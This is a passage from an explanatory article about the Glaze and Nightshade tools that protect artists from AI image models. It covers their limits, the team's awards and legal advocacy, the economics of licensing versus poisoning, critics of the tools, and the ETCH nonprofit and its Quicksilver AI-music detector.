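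The two sides are closer than the Glaze Project's reply suggests. The team interprets the 2024 study by Hönig and colleagues as a claim that imperfect protection is worse than none. In the study's introduction, Hönig and colleagues say that such tools cannot reliably protect artists and call for other measures. The team describes Glaze as a first step that should help artists while slower legal efforts take effect.

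### Copying a style from one picture

All of these attacks on Glaze involve a mimic who trains a model on the artist's work. When VentureBeat asked in 2024 whether version 2.0 would protect artists from DALL·E 3 or Midjourney, Zhao said that Stable Diffusion was by far the main tool for mimicry and that there was "no easy way" to imitate an artist with DALL·E 3, Adobe's Firefly or Google's Gemini.

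In March 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT an image tool that could redraw a user's photograph in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company, and the results spread across social media. OpenAI then blocked some requests for the styles of living artists, according to the paper LightShed. The Ghibli pictures are not a fair test of Glaze, because the Glaze team never claimed to protect styles that a model already contains. The harder case is a user who uploads a single painting by a little-known illustrator and asks for something new that looks like it, without fine-tuning a model or even knowing the illustrator's name.

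A cloak can only help here if it misleads the finished model as it processes the picture. Glaze computes the cloak against an image model that the team can run, and a commercial model may interpret the same picture quite differently. Cloaks did work on other models in the 2023 tests, but those models had all trained on several cloaked pictures, so the results can't show what happens when a model is given one picture once. According to CG Channel, the project promised "some protection" in its April 2024 FAQ when someone uses a model to restyle an existing image. That wording predates the 2025 models and doesn't specify how much protection to expect.

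Artists have begun to test the tools' protection themselves. In *How "protected" are we?*, a post on the art-teaching site Proko, an artist describes giving an AI model a drawing that had taken several hours to process with both Glaze and Nightshade at standard strength. The model correctly described a comic scene about waiting for a bus, read the Portuguese speech bubble and got only the signature wrong. It then offered to make something based on the picture.

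The artist wondered whether a stronger setting would have worked better, but neither program is designed to stop a finished model from recognizing a subject. A useful test would be to have a current model make new drawings in the artist's style, once from the original and once from the cloaked version, and have other artists judge the results without knowing which version was used for each.

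## Awards and the tools' part in artists' resistance to generative AI

Glaze won its main research awards before the strongest attacks on it appeared. In August 2023, five months after the beta came out, the Glaze paper won a Distinguished Paper Award at the USENIX Security Symposium, a leading computer security conference, and shared that year's Internet Defense Prize. Researchers published the noisy upscaling attack ten months later.

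### The two USENIX awards

USENIX, a computing association, runs the symposium. According to USENIX (2023), 285 reviewers assessed 1,444 submissions without knowing who wrote them, and the proceedings contain 422 papers. In the university's announcement, Redenbaugh refers to "thousands" of submissions a year, which is too high for 2023. Any reviewer could nominate papers for the two awards. A committee of eight reviewers then discussed the nominees and voted.

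The Distinguished Paper Award goes to the research the committee considers the best at the conference. Hycrypt's volunteer list, *Best Papers from Top Computer Security Conferences*, has 16 winners for 2023, about one in 26 accepted papers.

The Internet Defense Prize is rarer and has a more practical aim. Facebook, now Meta, created it with USENIX in 2014. Leontiadis (2016), writing for Facebook, complained that security research focused too much on breaking things and too little on protecting people. The prize therefore goes to researchers who combine a working prototype with a significant contribution to internet security. Glaze was a natural candidate because the team had already released the program to the public.

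Glaze's co-winner, *TreeSync*, covers part of a new standard for encrypted group messaging. Wallez, Protzenko and colleagues (2023) wrote a specification that a computer can check and proved that it keeps a group's membership records consistent and authentic, given minimal assumptions about the rest of the system. They also found a new attack, and the standard's latest draft adopted several of their fixes. Glaze has no such proof, and its team could only test it against attacks they knew about or could invent. According to HGI (2023), a security research institute in Bochum, second place went to Fuzztruction, a method for finding bugs in software that handles complex file formats.

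It is unclear how much money the Glaze team received in 2023, and the prize has varied too much for other years to be a good guide. It was $50,000 in its first year. In 2021 it was $200,000, split into awards of $100,000, $60,000 and $40,000 (USENIX, 2021). In 2026 the winners shared $25,000 among three institutions, according to IMDEA Networks (2026), one of the three.

Meta's involvement in the prize is awkward because the company also trains image generators. Its plan to train AI on users' posts later drove hundreds of thousands of people to Cara. USENIX describes the 2023 prize as "funded by Meta", while Redenbaugh calls Meta a part sponsor. The USENIX committee has picked the winners independently of Meta since 2022, so the prize does not show that Meta approved of Glaze.

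The awards also did not show how long a cloak would last. Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, two of the four researchers behind noisy upscaling, shared another Distinguished Paper Award at the same symposium. Two years later, the symposium accepted the LightShed paper. A good defence and a good attack on it can both be valuable research, and an artist choosing a tool in 2026 should give more weight to the later work.

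### Awards for the team and for individuals

Zheng shares all five of the team's awards but none of the three that went to individuals.

| Award | Year | Recipient | Shared by Zheng? |
|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security Distinguished Paper Award | 2023 | The six authors of the Glaze paper | Yes |
| Internet Defense Prize | 2023 | The six authors of the Glaze paper | Yes |
| Chicago Innovation Award | 2023 | SAND Lab | Yes |
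| TIME Best Inventions, special mention | 2023 | Glaze | Yes |
| Concept Art Association Community Impact Award | 2024 | The Glaze and Nightshade team | Yes |
| Forbes 30 Under 30 | 2024 | Shawn Shan, Emily Wenger and Jenna Cryan | No |
| MIT Technology Review Innovator of the Year | 2024 | Shawn Shan | No |
| TIME100 AI | 2024 | Ben Zhao | No |

Forbes put the three younger researchers in its consumer technology category after its editors approached the team about Glaze. According to the University of Chicago, Shan led the design of the algorithm, the evaluation and the software, Cryan led the user studies, and Wenger gave general support. MIT Technology Review gave Shan an award along with a place on its list of innovators under 35. Zheng and Zhao had made the same list in 2005 and 2006, long before Glaze, according to Innovators Under 35's *Shawn Shan* (2024).

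Age limits kept Zheng off the Forbes and MIT Technology Review lists, but they don't explain her absence from TIME's. TIME's *Ben Zhao* (2024) credits "Zhao and his team" with inventing Nightshade and doesn't name her. *Ben Y. Zhao*, a biography from LightBox Expo, an annual convention for artists, lists the Internet Defense Prize and the Community Impact Award among his honors without saying that they went to a team.

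Nightshade doesn't appear to have won an award of its own. The team presented the paper at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, but hycrypt's list of that year's distinguished papers doesn't include it. TIME's profile of Zhao is mostly about Nightshade, and the Community Impact Award covered both programs.

The team seems to value that last award most. Zhao accepted it in October 2024 and wrote on the Glaze Project's Bluesky account that it was "more meaningful than any other award we've received". It is one of the Concept Art Awards, which are judged by a panel of industry experts, according to LightBox Expo's *2024 Concept Art Awards*. The Concept Art Association had also hosted the 2022 town hall where Zhao offered the lab's help, so the award came from an ally. It is good evidence that organized artists appreciated the team's work, but it gives little indication of whether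 a cloak will survive an attack.

### Lawsuits, lobbying and conventions

In their conference slides, Shan and colleagues list Karla Ortiz, Kelly McKernan and the cartoonist Sarah Andersen among Glaze's collaborators. In January 2023, the three artists sued Stability AI, Midjourney and the art site DeviantArt for copyright infringement. In August 2024, a federal judge allowed their main copyright claims to proceed but did not decide whether training on scraped art is legal.

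A cloak can offer artists some protection during the years a lawsuit takes, but it can't compensate them for copying that has already happened, as a court can.

According to his LightBox Expo biography, Zhao is also a key technical expert in several class actions over AI, including *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which book authors sued the developer of Claude. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, to settle claims over pirated copies. The judge had already ruled that training on books could be fair use, a legal exception that allows some copying without permission, so the case did not establish that developers must pay to train on work they acquire legally.

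By August 2023 the team was also talking to the US Copyright Office, legislators, union members and EGAIR, a European group that campaigns for AI regulation. In its slides, the team places this work alongside that year's Hollywood strikes and Senate hearings and calls it "a small step in the big picture". Zhao now works with state legislators in California and Illinois. In December 2025 he testified alongside people from the creative industries, using code and benchmarks to argue that data privacy is possible at scale. Such testimony is useful because legislators can't easily judge a company's claim that a safeguard is impractical. Shan hopes to build tools that help regulators audit AI models and enforce the law.

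Much of the outreach has taken place at artists' conventions. At LightBox Expo in October 2023, Zhao and Ortiz joined the artists Steven Zapata, Mia Araujo and Jon Lam for a panel on Glaze called "Create, Don't Scrape". Its subjects included the tool's design, use and limitations. The panel shared its name with a campaign Lam had founded with his wife, Gen. According to LightBox Expo's *Jon Lam*, the campaign connects artists with computer scientists, lawmakers and lawyers.

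Zhao also brought WebGlaze invitations to a convention in March 2025 and about 500 more to a LightBox Expo panel that October. The October panel also covered court decisions and proposed laws. Five hundred invitations are few compared with millions of downloads, but a panel also lets the team explain what a cloak can't do.

### Protection that needs no permission

Opt-outs and registries are the main alternative to Glaze and Nightshade for artists who want to keep their work out of training data. An artist opts out by telling developers not to use a picture, and a registry collects these requests so that developers can check them in one place. In December 2022, Stability AI agreed to let artists opt out of the next version of Stable Diffusion through Spawning's scheme.

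These systems work only if developers cooperate. TIME says that before Nightshade, artists could only ask developers not to train on their work, and that developers had no incentive to comply and no one to make them. This overlooks Glaze, which came out ten months before Nightshade, although it was never meant to deter scraping.

Glaze and Nightshade do not depend on developers' cooperation, because a crawler that ignores an opt-out still collects the altered picture. However, their protection is less certain than that of an opt-out, which works completely if the developer respects it. An artist can opt out and also alter the picture in case a developer ignores the opt-out.

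### Whether Nightshade can make licensing cheaper

Nightshade's economic aim, to make scraping cost more than licensing, is harder to achieve than its technical one. Suppose a developer wants $N$ pictures. Each costs $\ell$ to license or $c$ to check for poison. Let $H$ be the other expected losses from scraping, including legal costs and damage from any poison that the check misses. Ignoring the pictures the developer throws away, licensing is cheaper only if

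$$N\ell < Nc + H$$

Suppose that the developer wants five billion pictures and rents graphics processors for $2 an hour, each of which checks one picture a second. These are illustrative figures, not measurements of LightShed or any other detector. The cost of checking them all is

$$5{,}000{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{\$2}{3{,}600} \approx \$2.8\text{ million}$$

At one cent per picture, licensing would cost $50 million, so it would be cheaper only if $H$ exceeded about $47 million. Checking would cost more if each new version of Nightshade forced developers to build a new detector, but it would have to cost about 18 times as much to match even a one-cent licence.

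So most of Nightshade's economic effect would have to come from poisoned images that the detector misses. LightShed detects the current version almost perfectly, which makes that difficult. Legal risk could have a far larger economic effect. The Anthropic settlement was more than 500 times the checking cost in this example, although it concerned pirated books and doesn't set a price for pictures on the open web.

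There is also no confirmed case of Nightshade damaging a company's released model. Even admiring accounts describe only what it might do. Innovators Under 35 says enough poison "could permanently break models", and TIME says the tool's popularity "might make developers think twice".

This lack of visible damage is somewhat surprising given the experiments. Nightshade had almost a million downloads by autumn 2024. If each download led to ten altered pictures, spread evenly over 10,000 subjects, there would be about 1,000 per subject. In the paper's tests, 200 or fewer were enough. But the number of altered pictures is unknown, and those of a given subject may not all point it towards the same target. Developers may also be filtering them out or relying on collections made before 2024, such as LAION-5B.

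If Nightshade had made scraping unprofitable, companies would probably have changed how they obtain pictures, but none has publicly credited the tool with such a change. Nightshade could still have spoiled some experiments without the public knowing, because developers have little reason to announce a failed training run. It could also have made a small developer more careful about its sources. Companies' use of licensed training data isn't good evidence that Nightshade had an effect, because some used such data before the tool existed. Adobe introduced Firefly in March 2023 and said it had trained the model on its own stock library, openly licensed work and pictures whose copyright had expired.

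### Critics and artists who use AI

Supporters of generative AI attacked the team behind Glaze on social media after its release. Some artists also oppose the wider campaign against generative AI. In September 2023, more than 70 artists who use the technology signed an open letter asking the US Congress to include them in discussions about regulating it. They saw it as another artistic medium and thought it could open creative work to more people.

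Glaze doesn't prevent anyone from using AI in this way. An artist who wants to train a model on their own paintings can keep clean originals and post cloaked copies. The conflict is greater with Nightshade because it is designed to damage models that other people may use, including artists who had no say in how the developer collected its data. Zheng's assurance to developers who use data ethically is fair if they get clean files from people who agreed to share them, but developers who consider training on public pictures legitimate will not accept her definition of ethical use.

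Licensing could also favour the largest companies. If every developer had to pay for pictures, a company like Meta could afford far more than a university group or a volunteer project. This is not a good reason for artists to give their work away, since a small developer can copy a style as easily as a large one. But success for Nightshade could leave fewer companies in control of image generation, even if those companies paid artists.

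Zhao is also concerned about the supply of new art. He told TIME that without original human work, AI systems would be "stuck in a static state" and repeat the same content. If he is right, developers have their own reason to want artists to keep working. But each developer can benefit from new art that others pay for, so this may not persuade any one company to buy licences.

### ETCH and Quicksilver

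Zheng and Zhao have since founded a nonprofit, Ethical Technology and Computing for Humanity (ETCH), which the Glaze Project announced in December 2025. According to the University of Chicago, ETCH funds research and turns technical findings into practical advice for creative workers. Its board members and advisers come from the university's computer science department and its law, medical and business schools.

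The university also links ETCH to Quicksilver, a program that detects AI-generated music. The SAND Lab had found that AI songs made up close to half of weekly releases, though most attracted few listeners. Even professional musicians did only slightly better than chance at telling AI songs from human work. Stanley Wu, a PhD student, led the development of Quicksilver with Zheng, Zhao and two undergraduates, Naryna Azizpour and Viresh Mittal.

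Quicksilver looks for faint traces that AI music generators leave in songs, particularly those from Suno and Udio, two popular services. A listener plays a song on any streaming service and presses "Analyze". The tool runs as an extension for Chrome and Microsoft Edge or as a Mac app, and doesn't upload the audio. Like Glaze, it needs no cooperation from the companies involved. It helps people decide what to listen to after a model has produced a song, but does nothing to keep an artist's work out of training data, as Glaze does.

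Quicksilver's developers will also have to keep updating it as music generators improve. They want to minimize false positives, which could lead listeners to reject a human musician's work as AI-generated. This is hard because AI songs are a large share of releases but probably a much smaller share of what people play. If 2% of the songs listeners check were AI-generated, and Quicksilver caught all of them but also flagged 1% of human songs, it would correctly flag 200 of every 10,000 songs and wrongly flag 98. About a third of its warnings would then be about music made by people.
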